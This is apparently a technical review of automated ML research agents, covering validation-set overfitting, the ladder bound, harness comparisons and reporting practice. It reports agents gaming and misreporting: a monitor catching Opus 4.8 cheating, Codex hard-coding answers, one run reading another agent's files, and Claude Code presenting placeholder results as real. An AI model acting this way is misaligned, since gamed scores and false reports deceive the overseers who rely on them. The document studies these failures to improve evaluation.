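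The true number may be higher, since the monitor can miss cheating that leaves no clear trace. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat. It warns that this may not hold for future models.

### Larger models and a Claude checkpoint

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also ran searches that scored ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. They used open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and gave the agents Petri scores as feedback. Refusing more requests was the easiest way to look safer on all ten. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 on the combined measure, but they rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best attempt that passed scored 21.6, less than half as much, and only just met the limit on refusals.

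Anthropic then used the same approach on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, did the research. It could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

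The comparison is less impressive than these figures suggest. Sonnet 5 received Petri scores throughout the search. The reported 65% is the best of those scores, so it includes selection bias, and it was not confirmed on a separate held-out test. The production procedure also has to cover far more than these ten failures. The experiment shows that agents can search for useful data directly on a frontier model, but it does not show that a method found on a small model would transfer to a frontier model, which was the problem in the Sonnet 4 trial. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

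## Testing whether research agents overfit a reused validation set

Most of the searches described so far score many candidates on the same validation data. Each score provides a little information about those data, so a long search can overfit to them. Anthropic's weak-to-strong study increased this risk by allowing unlimited submissions. Bertran and colleagues looked for such overfitting on eight tasks. They found little when agents received only scores, but a lot when agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score.

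### How repeated scores can mislead

Suppose a validation set has 5,000 yes-or-no questions, and an agent that knows nothing about the answers submits 500 sets of random guesses. Each set scores close to 50%, but picking the best one gives a score of about 52% because of selection bias.

The agent can gain much more from the 500 scores by combining the sets of answers. It keeps every set that scored above 50%, reverses the answers in those that scored below, and takes a majority vote on each question. After the reversals, every set is slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 60%. On new questions, the same method would still score 50%.

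Overfitting a reused validation set is called adaptive overfitting when later submissions depend on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied it in machine-learning competitions, where participants can repeatedly check their submissions against a leaderboard. Researchers don't normally submit random guesses, so an example that relies on them shows how bad the problem could get rather than how bad it usually is.

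### Benchmarks that stayed informative

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had by then tuned image classifiers on the two datasets for almost ten years. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

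If the drop came from tuning on the old images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more. On CIFAR-10, a model's accuracy on the new images was roughly

$$a_{\text{new}}=1.69\,a_{\text{old}}-72.7$$

in per cent. Models with 93% and 98% on the old images would therefore score about 84.5% and 92.9% on the new ones, so a lead of 5 points grows to 8.5. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they built an ImageNet test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models almost regained their original accuracy. A small amount of overfitting could still be hidden in the drop, because nobody can measure exactly how much harder the new images were.

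Competitions on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner comparison because the site usually splits each test set at random, shows participants their scores on one part, and uses the other part only for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting. In competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores typically differed by less than 1 percentage point, even for the top tenth of submissions.

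The exceptions had unusual test sets. In one competition, the public part had only 90 examples. In another, about 4,000 brain recordings came from seven people, so the examples were far from independent. Some of the earlier studies also used small evaluation sets to guide their searches, such as DiscoPOP's 80 MT-Bench questions, so the Kaggle results are less reassuring about those studies.

The lack of overfitting has several possible explanations. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that competing models often make nearly the same predictions. A hundred similar models have fewer chances of a lucky score than a hundred unrelated ones. Bertran and colleagues test another explanation, that a successful training method usually has a very short description and so can't contain much information about particular validation examples.

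### How often hyperparameter tuning overfits

Ordinary hyperparameter tuning searches over settings such as the learning rate, without an agent that rewrites code. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies. They looked for cases where tuning had found a good setting and then replaced it with one that had a better validation score but a worse test score. They call this overtuning and measure it relative to what tuning could have gained:

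$$\text{relative overtuning}=\frac{e_{\text{final}}-e_{\text{best}}}{e_{\text{first}}-e_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $e_{\text{first}}$ is the test error of the first setting, $e_{\text{final}}$ is the test error of the setting with the best validation score at the end, and $e_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest test error among the settings that held the top validation score at some point. If these errors are 20%, 16% and 15%, the value is 0.2, which means tuning lost a fifth of its possible gain. If the final error is 21% instead, the value is 1.2 and the first setting would have been the better choice.

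Among the runs that remained after excluding the 38.5% in which tuning barely improved the test score, about 60% had no overtuning and about 10% had an overtuning value above 1. Overtuning was almost absent in some of the seven studies, but in two it affected more than half of the runs.

Schneider and colleagues looked more closely at one of those two studies, which used tables of 500 to 5,000 examples. The odds of any overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many different splits of the data, cut the odds by almost 40% compared with a single split. Longer tuning raised the odds at first, but the effect levelled off.

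In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks to measure the effect of tuning directly on the test set. In each run they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings, then compared the setting with the best validation score to the one with the best test score. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, but by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a dataset of about 4,000 sentence pairs. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods chose the same setting.

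The ranking of the models hardly changed, because tuning on the test set raised all their scores by similar amounts. Fregonara and colleagues argue that the practice is fairly harmless if every model in a comparison gets the same treatment. Automated searches often don't meet that condition, since the winner may be the best of hundreds of candidates while the baseline has had only one run. They also point out that random settings don't depend on earlier scores. An agent could overfit more because it uses those scores to decide what to try next.

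### Rebuilding a result from a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues tested agents running Claude Opus on eight tasks, which covered census data, synthetic gene data, film-review sentences (SST-2), two sets of photographs, image generation, language modelling and reward modelling. In the reward-modelling task, the agent improved a model based on GPT-2. The training data were 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The validation and held-out sets had 5,000 pairs each.

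If a method is good in general, another agent should be able to repeat its success from a brief description. Bertran and colleagues tested this in four steps:

1. An agent edits the training code, trains a model and receives its validation score, for up to several hundred attempts. Each new best score is a checkpoint.
2. A second agent reads the record of the search and describes the method behind a checkpoint in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
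3. A fresh agent receives only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. It trains a model without any tuning and never sees the validation data.
4. The software compares the validation scores of the original and rebuilt models.

One 64-token prompt for SST-2 specifies a small published language model, the optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and batch size, with an instruction to train until time runs out. This is enough because the fresh agent can already fine-tune a model.

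With either 32 or 64 tokens, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. All four reward-model checkpoints passed.

In a separate test on language modelling, Bertran and colleagues repeatedly shortened the description of a method with about 30 non-standard choices. Performance held up with descriptions as short as 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8 tokens, when the description was too short to include the batch size and two details of the network.

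However, the 5% limit is loose enough that a model with 90% accuracy counts as a successful copy of one with 94%. Many of the gains in earlier sections are much smaller than 5%, such as the 0.81% that Ning and colleagues' agents achieved on Parameter Golf, so they could come entirely from overfitting and still pass the test.

Bertran and colleagues also gave fresh agents an empty prompt, to check whether they already knew the winning methods. These agents did about as well as the original agent's first attempt. On the gene data, they reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the best models from the searches with one-bit feedback, so the prompts clearly mattered. But the figures were 91.1% and 94.3% on SST-2, and 79.2% and 81.9% on the census data. Both differences are within the 5% limit, so an agent with no description could have passed on those two tasks.

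### One bit of feedback per trial

The other test limits what the searching agent learns. After each trial, the software reports to the agent only whether the new model beat the best one so far. Bertran and colleagues call this a ladder mechanism, after Blum and Hardt's algorithm for competitions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that the algorithm is based on the idea that a researcher only cares whether a model improved on the previous best. The original algorithm publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, while the version for agents never reveals a score.

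Bertran and colleagues ran three searches with one-bit feedback and three with numerical scores on each of eight tasks. On every task, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than the others on held-out data. This suggests that agents mostly choose between methods that differ enough for a simple comparison to be useful. The same may not hold at the end of a long search, when the remaining improvements are tiny.

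### Deriving the ladder bound

One-bit feedback also makes it possible to prove a limit on overfitting. Take a single model that someone chose without looking at the validation data. Let $R$ be its true error rate on data from the same source and $\hat R$ its error rate on $n$ validation examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

$$P\big(|\hat R-R|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

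An agent's final model depends on the validation data only through the replies "better" and "not better". If the training data, the random seeds and everything else independent of the validation data are held constant, each possible sequence of replies leads to one model. The list of models the agent could produce is therefore fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, and the bound only has to cover the models on that list.

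Suppose the agent can make $T$ queries, and consider the model at its $j$-th improvement. The first query always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. The other $j-1$ improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining $T-1$ queries, so the number of possible models is at most

$$N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

The probability that any of these models has a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $N_j$ times the probability for one model. Setting this equal to an allowed failure probability $\delta_j$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

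$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and at most seven improvements. They divided a total failure probability of 5% equally among the seven, so $\delta_j$ is about 0.00714. For the first improvement, with 5,000 validation examples, $\ln(2/0.00714)=5.63$. Dividing by 10,000 (twice the number of examples) and taking the square root gives 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

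| Improvement | Possible models | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The number of possible models rises to almost 14 million, but the gap only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of that number. If the software returned exact accuracies instead, each reply could take 5,001 values, and by the same argument the gap could reach about 21 points after 50 queries. Increasing the validation set to 50,000 examples shrinks the gap at the seventh improvement from 4.7 to 1.5 points.

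The bound can confirm large improvements but not small ones. With 5,000 examples, the intervals for the first and seventh improvements overlap unless validation accuracy rises by more than 7.1 points between them. Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter version for accuracies far from 50%. For the final CIFAR-10 model, which had a validation accuracy of 93.9%, this version puts the true accuracy between 2.5 points below and 2.0 points above that figure. The differences they observed between validation and held-out accuracy were smaller, from 0 to 1.9 points across the five classification tasks.

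### When agents could see the validation examples

If short prompts can reproduce only real improvements, they should fail when an agent has overfitted. To check this, Bertran and colleagues encouraged overfitting. They gave the agents the validation examples and told them that their sole objective was to maximise the validation score and that earlier agents had achieved very strong results. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set (from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels.

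The agents soon began to train on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Fresh agents then tried to rebuild each result from a prompt of up to 128 tokens. In the table, a rebuilt model is a failure if the original beat it by more than 5%.

| | Failed to reproduce | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted checkpoints | 38 | 0 |
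| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

The test caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 6 of the 64 others. These false alarms are unsurprising because a short prompt can leave out something important about a good method.

This is strong evidence that the test detects crude overfitting. Training on the validation examples produces a large advantage that a fresh agent can't repeat without those examples. The experiment is weaker evidence that the test detects overfitting from trying many seeds or making many minor adjustments, because those gains are smaller and could easily stay below the 5% limit.

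### What the guarantees cover

The ladder bound is a mathematical guarantee about the searching agent's own models. It requires a loss between 0 and 1, so it covers the error rates in the five classification tasks but not the reward model's log-loss, which has no upper limit. The limits on queries and improvements also have to be set before the search starts, because choosing them afterwards to get a narrower interval would invalidate the guarantee.

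The prompt test provides only a weak guarantee, and only for the rebuilt model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound for a 32-token prompt is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens, including nonsense, as equally likely. The evidence that ordinary searches overfit little therefore comes from the experiments rather than this bound.

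Both guarantees assume that the validation data can influence the agent only through the replies or the prompt. A language model's training data may include a public benchmark, which would violate this assumption. Bertran and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, because the agents improved gradually over many attempts, but they recommend repeating the tests on data collected after the model's training.

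Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to new data from the same source. Bertran and colleagues took their validation and held-out sets from the same collections and trained most models for 5 to 10 minutes. The programs from *Auto-Research Arena* that fell behind the starting program in hour-long runs could have passed both tests, because their problem was the length of training, not the choice of validation examples. Testing whether a gain carries over to a larger model or another task requires a separate experiment.

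### Coding agents that memorised answers

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, July 2026) shows that agents' results depend heavily on the feedback they receive. The agents wrote a program for an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The program receives an automatic transcript of a recording and has to identify the verses and divide the transcript between them, or reject the recording if it is not a recitation. The agents wrote ordinary code and did not train a model, but they used the same loop as Karpathy's autoresearch.

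The study compared Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. The score is the sum of the errors in identifying verses, dividing the text and rejecting other recordings, so lower is better. An empty program scores 2.0.

In the first experiment, the agents improved their programs on the same 258 recordings that determined the final score, and the software printed the correct verses whenever a program made a mistake. All six runs arrived at the same basic algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and wrote no answers into its programs. Codex ran 16 to 30 experiments, and its final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers. One program had a lookup entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its correct verse.

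In the second experiment, the agents could use 151 recordings, and the researchers kept the other 107 for a final test. The table shows average scores over three runs.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, recordings the agent used | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second experiment, recordings the agent used | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second experiment, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Same, without rejection errors | 0.121 | 0.085 |

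Codex's programs no longer contained any memorised verse numbers. Its large lead also disappeared on held-out recordings, but the full score is misleading. Only two of the held-out recordings were not recitations, and one Codex program accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to that program's score. On the rest of the task, Codex's programs did better than Claude Code's and varied less. Codex's extra work on the recordings it could see did not help much on new ones, but it did no harm.

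Askarbekuly and colleagues told both agents about the held-out recordings before the second experiment. In their conclusion, they credit "one paragraph of disclosure" with ending the memorisation. But they also held out some of the recordings, stopped printing the correct answers and isolated the runs from one another. They say elsewhere that the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. Removing the answers may have mattered most, since it left the agents with much less to memorise. A fair test of disclosure would change only what the agents know about the final test.

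The study also can't show that Codex generally memorises more than Claude Code, because it ran each agent only three times on one task. Its clearest result is that the same agent can write either a general program or a list of answers, depending on the setup.

The agents also found sources of information that the researchers had not planned for. One Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through shared version-control files. Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs in its long-term memory, although no later run used them. The researchers discarded the affected runs of the second experiment and gave each new run a separate copy of the project without the test data. A one-bit limit on feedback would need the same isolation, because an agent that can read another run's files can get more than one bit of information per trial.

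## How the searches compare in validation and reporting

A search result can mislead for reasons other than overfitting to reused validation data. The table therefore compares eight searches by how many candidates they tried, what tests the winning candidate went through afterwards and how much conditions changed in those tests.

| Search | Component | Score that ranked candidates | Size of one search | Evidence beyond that score | Furthest transfer tested |
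|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Optimizer | Accuracy or perplexity on small tasks | 200,000 to 300,000 programs, 20,000 to 30,000 of them trained | Larger models and other tasks | Language models with 7.5 billion parameters |
| DiscoRL (Disco103) | Update rule | Reward in 103 games | One rule, adjusted while 206 agents trained | Games outside the search | New kinds of game, larger agents |
| DiscoPOP | Preference loss | MT-Bench | About 100 losses | AlpacaEval and two other tasks, which also helped to choose the winner | New tasks and values of β |
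| Eureka | Reward function | Robot's fitness | 80 rewards | Same fitness measure | New seeds |
| DERL | Reward formula | Success on 20% of training tasks | 40 to 128 formulas | Tasks outside the search | New categories of task |
| CLIMB | Data mixture | Accuracy on three benchmarks | 112 mixtures | Three similar benchmarks, perplexity | Training on 400 billion tokens |
| Auto-Research Arena | Training script | One of nine efficiency measures | Up to 100 experiments | Same validation text | Runs six times as long |
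| Anthropic's second study | Training method | Three to five benchmarks per failure | About 150 attempts per failure | A withheld benchmark and audits | Models up to 4.7 times as large |

All eight searches ranked candidates by a score that was practical to compute many times. They differ most in the evidence available beyond that score. DiscoRL, DERL and Anthropic's second study tested their results on games, tasks or benchmarks that the search had not used. Eureka has the least evidence of this kind, but that matters little to users who plan to run a new search for every task.

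The resources used by the searches are hard to compare because researchers report them in different units. DiscoPOP's training runs took about 400 chip-hours, while Anthropic reported spending $18,000 on its first agent study. For Lion, Chen and colleagues report a total of about 3,000 chip-days. A single search used 100 chips for 72 hours, or 300 chip-days. The total also covers another round that started from the best program found so far, and repeated searches, which were needed because results varied a lot from one search to the next.

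The final comparisons also rest on few training runs. Lion's ImageNet results average three runs, DERL's main results four and Eureka's five. DiscoPOP's error bars on AlpacaEval don't include variation between training seeds, and every Arena experiment used the same training seed.

Several teams published results unfavorable to their own methods. Lion made no difference to perplexity on a large text collection, DiscoPOP collapsed at high values of β, the Arena programs fell behind in hour-long runs, and one of Anthropic's methods did not measurably improve Claude Sonnet 4. These results help other developers see where a method is likely to fail.

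### Separating the search from its starting point

A search can end with a good program even if the search method adds little, because it started from a good program or because people had already limited the allowed candidates to sensible choices. To measure what the search method adds, researchers need to compare it with a simpler method that has the same starting point, the same allowed changes and at least the same budget.

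The evolutionary search that found Lion beat both random sampling and a search over AdamW's constants alone, even though these baselines had four times its compute. But it started from AdamW, while random sampling generated programs from scratch, so part of its lead over random sampling came from the starting point. The search over constants also started from AdamW but couldn't change the formula, so beating it doesn't show that evolution was the best way to find the changes. A baseline that made random edits to AdamW without selecting among them would have tested that.

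Researchers faced the same problem earlier in neural architecture search, which automates the design of a network's layers and connections. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) cites Li and Talwalkar (2020) and Yang and others (2019) as evidence that random search is a strong baseline there. If randomly drawn networks do about as well as the winner of an elaborate search, most of the credit belongs to the people who defined the set of networks to search. A team can also overstate the benefit of a new network by training it with better settings than the old one, because the measured gain then includes the effect of the settings.

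Recent work on language-model searches suggests that the design of a search can matter a great deal, but that a more complicated design isn't necessarily better. Tanveer (2026) found that a redesigned search could make up for using a smaller language model. But according to Gupta and colleagues, Gideoni and others (2026) found that simple baselines matched sophisticated systems for evolving code, and that performance depended mainly on the prompts and the space of allowed programs.

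### Greedy search on 18 research tasks

Research agents usually come with their own code editors and other tools, so differences in their results may come from the tools. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents the same editor, the same software for running experiments and the same language model, GPT-5.4, so only the search strategy differed. The 18 tasks covered ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and learning from few examples, and each began with a working published method.

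An agent had 100 steps per task, where a step was one run of the validation command. It saw only validation scores. At the end, the software took the program with the best validation score and tested it once on held-out data. Each agent attempted each task three times, for 324 runs in total. The score for a run was

$$\hat p=\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_{\text{agent}}-p_{\text{baseline}}}{|p_{\text{best}}-p_{\text{worst}}|}\right)$$

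where $p_{\text{agent}}$ and $p_{\text{baseline}}$ are the test results of the agent's program and the original method, and $p_{\text{best}}$ and $p_{\text{worst}}$ are the best and worst possible results. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70%, for example, scores 0.1. A program that does worse than the original scores 0, so a lucky run raises the average by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

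The table shows the average scores. The last column, calculated from the published results, leaves out PrivacyMeter, a task about how much a model reveals of its training data.

| Agent | Search strategy | All 18 tasks | Without PrivacyMeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a written journal | 0.193 | 0.176 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps an edit only if the score improves | 0.192 | 0.169 |
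| AIDE | Tree search that also repairs failed programs | 0.178 | 0.157 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution | 0.151 | 0.158 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of attempts | 0.132 | 0.140 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.139 |

Autoresearch, the greedy strategy from Karpathy's loop, almost tied with the most complex agent. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' Arena results, where a similar search that made one change at a time came second with both language models.

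Zou and colleagues describe the top two as well above the other four, but much of their lead over OpenEvolve comes from one task, PrivacyMeter, on which Autoresearch scored 0.575 and OpenEvolve 0.032. Without that task, Autoresearch's overall lead over OpenEvolve shrinks from 0.041 to 0.012. Results also varied widely between attempts. On a continual-learning task, The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 over three attempts, with a spread of 0.339. The benchmark is good evidence that complexity alone does little to improve results, but weaker evidence for the exact ranking.

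The gaps between validation and test results were also large compared with the differences between agents. The average absolute gap ranged from 0.025 for The AI Scientist v2 to 0.045 for OpenEvolve. Some of this is ordinary noise, and the gap can go in either direction, but ranking the agents by validation score could easily have given a different order.

Agents that used more tokens did not do better. The AI Scientist v1 used the most, 2.3 million per run, and finished near the bottom. But every agent had 100 experiments, so this result concerns only the thinking between experiments, not whether running more of them would help.

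Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works best when many small edits help, and broader strategies do better when improvements are rare. They built an agent that starts greedily and switches to several parallel branches when its score stops improving. Its average score was 0.208, slightly higher than the other agents' averages. But they developed the idea from results on the same 18 tasks, so the comparison isn't an independent test, and they call the support for their idea preliminary. They also acknowledge that replacing each agent's own editor may have hurt some agents' performance.

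### Thirty harnesses on mathematical problems

Gupta and colleagues tested whether elaborate harnesses help, using many more repeats. They chose three mathematical problems, including packing circles into a space, because a program can score a solution without training a model. They ran four language models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on each problem, which gave 12 combinations and more than 3.1 million model responses in total.

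The baseline, sequential best-of-N, uses the language model to generate several variations of the best program so far, keeps the best result and repeats. With either of the two smallest models, a run had 100 rounds of 16 variations. Gupta and colleagues then added the parts of two published systems, OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover, one at a time. OpenEvolve keeps varied populations of programs and gives the model earlier ones to draw on. TTT-Discover uses a tree search that also explores less-visited programs. Every search method had the same number of model responses.

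Each harness had five runs per combination and the baseline had 30 or 100, so Gupta and colleagues compared the best of a harness's five runs with the best of five randomly drawn baseline runs. They repeated the draw 100,000 times and counted how often the harness won on at least 7 of the 12 combinations.

The best harness differed from the baseline only in starting from a random earlier program, instead of the best one, in 20% of rounds. It won a majority in 91.4% of the draws, with a p-value of 0.023, which would count as significant if this were the only harness tested. But with 30 harnesses, there is about an even chance that at least one gets a p-value that low by luck, if the tests are independent. Correcting for the number of harnesses raised the p-value to 0.678. The complete OpenEvolve system won a majority in only 3.3% of draws, the lowest rate in the study.

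None of the 30 harnesses was reliably better than the baseline across all combinations. Five runs per harness can miss a moderate improvement, so this doesn't prove that they were all equally good. Several harnesses appeared to help on particular problems. The results may differ for training procedures, where each candidate takes far longer to test and noise affects its score.

Gupta and colleagues recommend choosing the harness during the search. A run's score at the halfway point predicted its final score well, with rank correlations above 0.70 in 11 of 12 combinations. After a tenth of the run, the correlations were between 0 and 0.47, so stopping runs that early would discard many good ones.

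The best schedule started 12 runs with various harnesses and cut them to five, two and one at 25%, 50% and 75% of the full length. The total equals five full-length runs, because $(12+5+2+1)\times 0.25=5$. The schedule averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five baseline runs. Nearly nine-tenths of that gain came from one of the three problems, and on that problem one of the four models did worse with the schedule. The schedule was also the best of several, although all those in the main comparison beat the baseline on average. Stopping weak runs early looks useful, but three problems are too few to show that one schedule works in general.

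### What evaluations leave out

Readers can judge such comparisons only if they know how many attempts each system had and how researchers chose the result they reported. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) surveys benchmarks for research agents and looks for gaps between the evidence and the claims. It gives individual examples but does not estimate how common each problem is.

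Allowing more attempts can by itself double a score. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 Kaggle competitions. With one attempt per competition, an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview achieved a medal-level score 16.9% of the time. With eight attempts, it did so at least once in 34.1% of competitions. If every attempt had an independent 16.9% chance, the figure would be about 77%, so the extra attempts must often have succeeded on the same competitions. Both measured results are valid, but only the 16.9% figure describes what a user can expect from a single run.

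Human baselines can also be the best of several attempts without this being obvious. In RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts, the 32-hour human result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. Nobody worked on a task for 32 hours, which would have let them build on their earlier work. Another benchmark, ResearchGym, reports both the best of three runs and how often the agent succeeded. Its main agent beat the strongest available baseline in only one of 15 runs, which a best-of-three score alone would not show.

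Reports written by agents need checking against the agents' code. In AstaBench's tests of complete research projects, 16% of the assessments concerned steps that appeared complete in the agent's paper but were contradicted by its code or other files. A human check of 50 such gradings found 92% correct, so a few of these contradictions may be grading errors. In MLR-Bench, Claude Code presented unverified results based on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks. That test dates from 2025, and newer agents may do this less often, but confirming that requires inspecting their code.

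Zhang and colleagues found a contradiction in an earlier, eight-task version of FML-bench. In the results table, lower privacy scores counted as better, but the appendix set the target at 0.5, the score of an attacker who is only guessing. If the table shows raw attack scores, a program could rank higher by scoring below 0.5 without protecting privacy any better. The 18-task version may have fixed this, but its PrivacyMeter results are worth checking because they affect the ranking so much.

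Many papers also report the quality of the best candidate but not the resources used to find it, according to *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), a paper on agents that design data systems. The paper estimates that such searches can use billions of tokens. In its preliminary studies, testing one candidate took about four hours, so a search ran for weeks.

*Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) recommends reporting the best score at every level of spending, not just at the end. In the Arena benchmark's search for shorter training time with Claude Opus 5, four harnesses all reached 270 seconds, but GEAR needed 12 experiments, Arbor 39, beam search 50 and Heuresis 99. A table of final scores would hide this difference. But the benchmark checked quality only every 30 seconds of training, so small differences between the four programs could also have gone unnoticed.

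A system may not keep to its stated search budget. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined systems that automatically choose and tune models. One of them, ORCETRA, had 60 seconds to search but exceeded the limit on every dataset, with a median of 68 seconds and a maximum of 185. Comparing it with a system that stopped on time would favour ORCETRA, so researchers should measure the time each system uses themselves.

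### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of training runs determines how small a gain a comparison can detect. Suppose a new optimizer and a baseline each have $n$ runs with different seeds, and scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% power), the true gain $\delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so $\delta=2.80\,\mathrm{SE}$. Solving for $n$ gives

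$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

| True gain | Runs of each method |
|---|---|
| Half the standard deviation | 63 |
| Equal to the standard deviation | 16 |
| Twice the standard deviation | 4 |

These figures treat $\sigma$ as known. If researchers have to estimate it from the same runs, a t-test needs 17 runs of each method where the figures above give 16, and 6 where they give 4. With three runs of each, even the formula that treats $\sigma$ as known requires a gain of 2.3 standard deviations.

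DiscoPOP's lead over DPO on MT-Bench was about half the standard deviation, as roughly estimated from the two DPO models. Confirming a lead that small would take about 60 runs of each loss. At four chip-hours per run, that is about 480 chip-hours, more than the training for the whole search took.

Matched seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. If both methods use the same data order and starting weights in each pair of runs, some of the random variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired scores, 8 pairs are enough to detect a gain of one standard deviation. Changes to the network or the data may remove this correlation, so researchers should measure it before relying on it.

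The calculation applies to one comparison that researchers chose in advance. The runs used to select the winner can't count towards the total because of selection bias.

### What a report should contain

A reader needs the following information to judge a component found by search:

- The number of candidates tried, including those that failed. For normally distributed noise, this gives an upper limit on the expected selection bias, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ for $K$ candidates. With 100 candidates, the limit is about 3.0 standard deviations.
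- The cost of the whole search, including repeats, with the best score at several points along the way. Chip type, chip-hours and tokens are more useful than a price, which changes over time.
- A baseline tuned as carefully as the winner. Equal tuning removed most of Lion's apparent speed advantage on language models.
- New training runs for both the winner and the baseline, with seeds the search never used. Researchers should decide the number of runs before they see the results.
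- A test used only once, after all choices are final. During the search, a scorer that returns only "better" or "not better" can limit how much the agent learns about the validation data.
- Results at a second scale, such as a larger model or a longer run. If the learning-rate schedule depends on the length of training, researchers should adjust it for both methods.
- Failed transfers, with the model, data and settings involved. Without these details, another team can't tell whether the component itself failed or only the way someone applied it.
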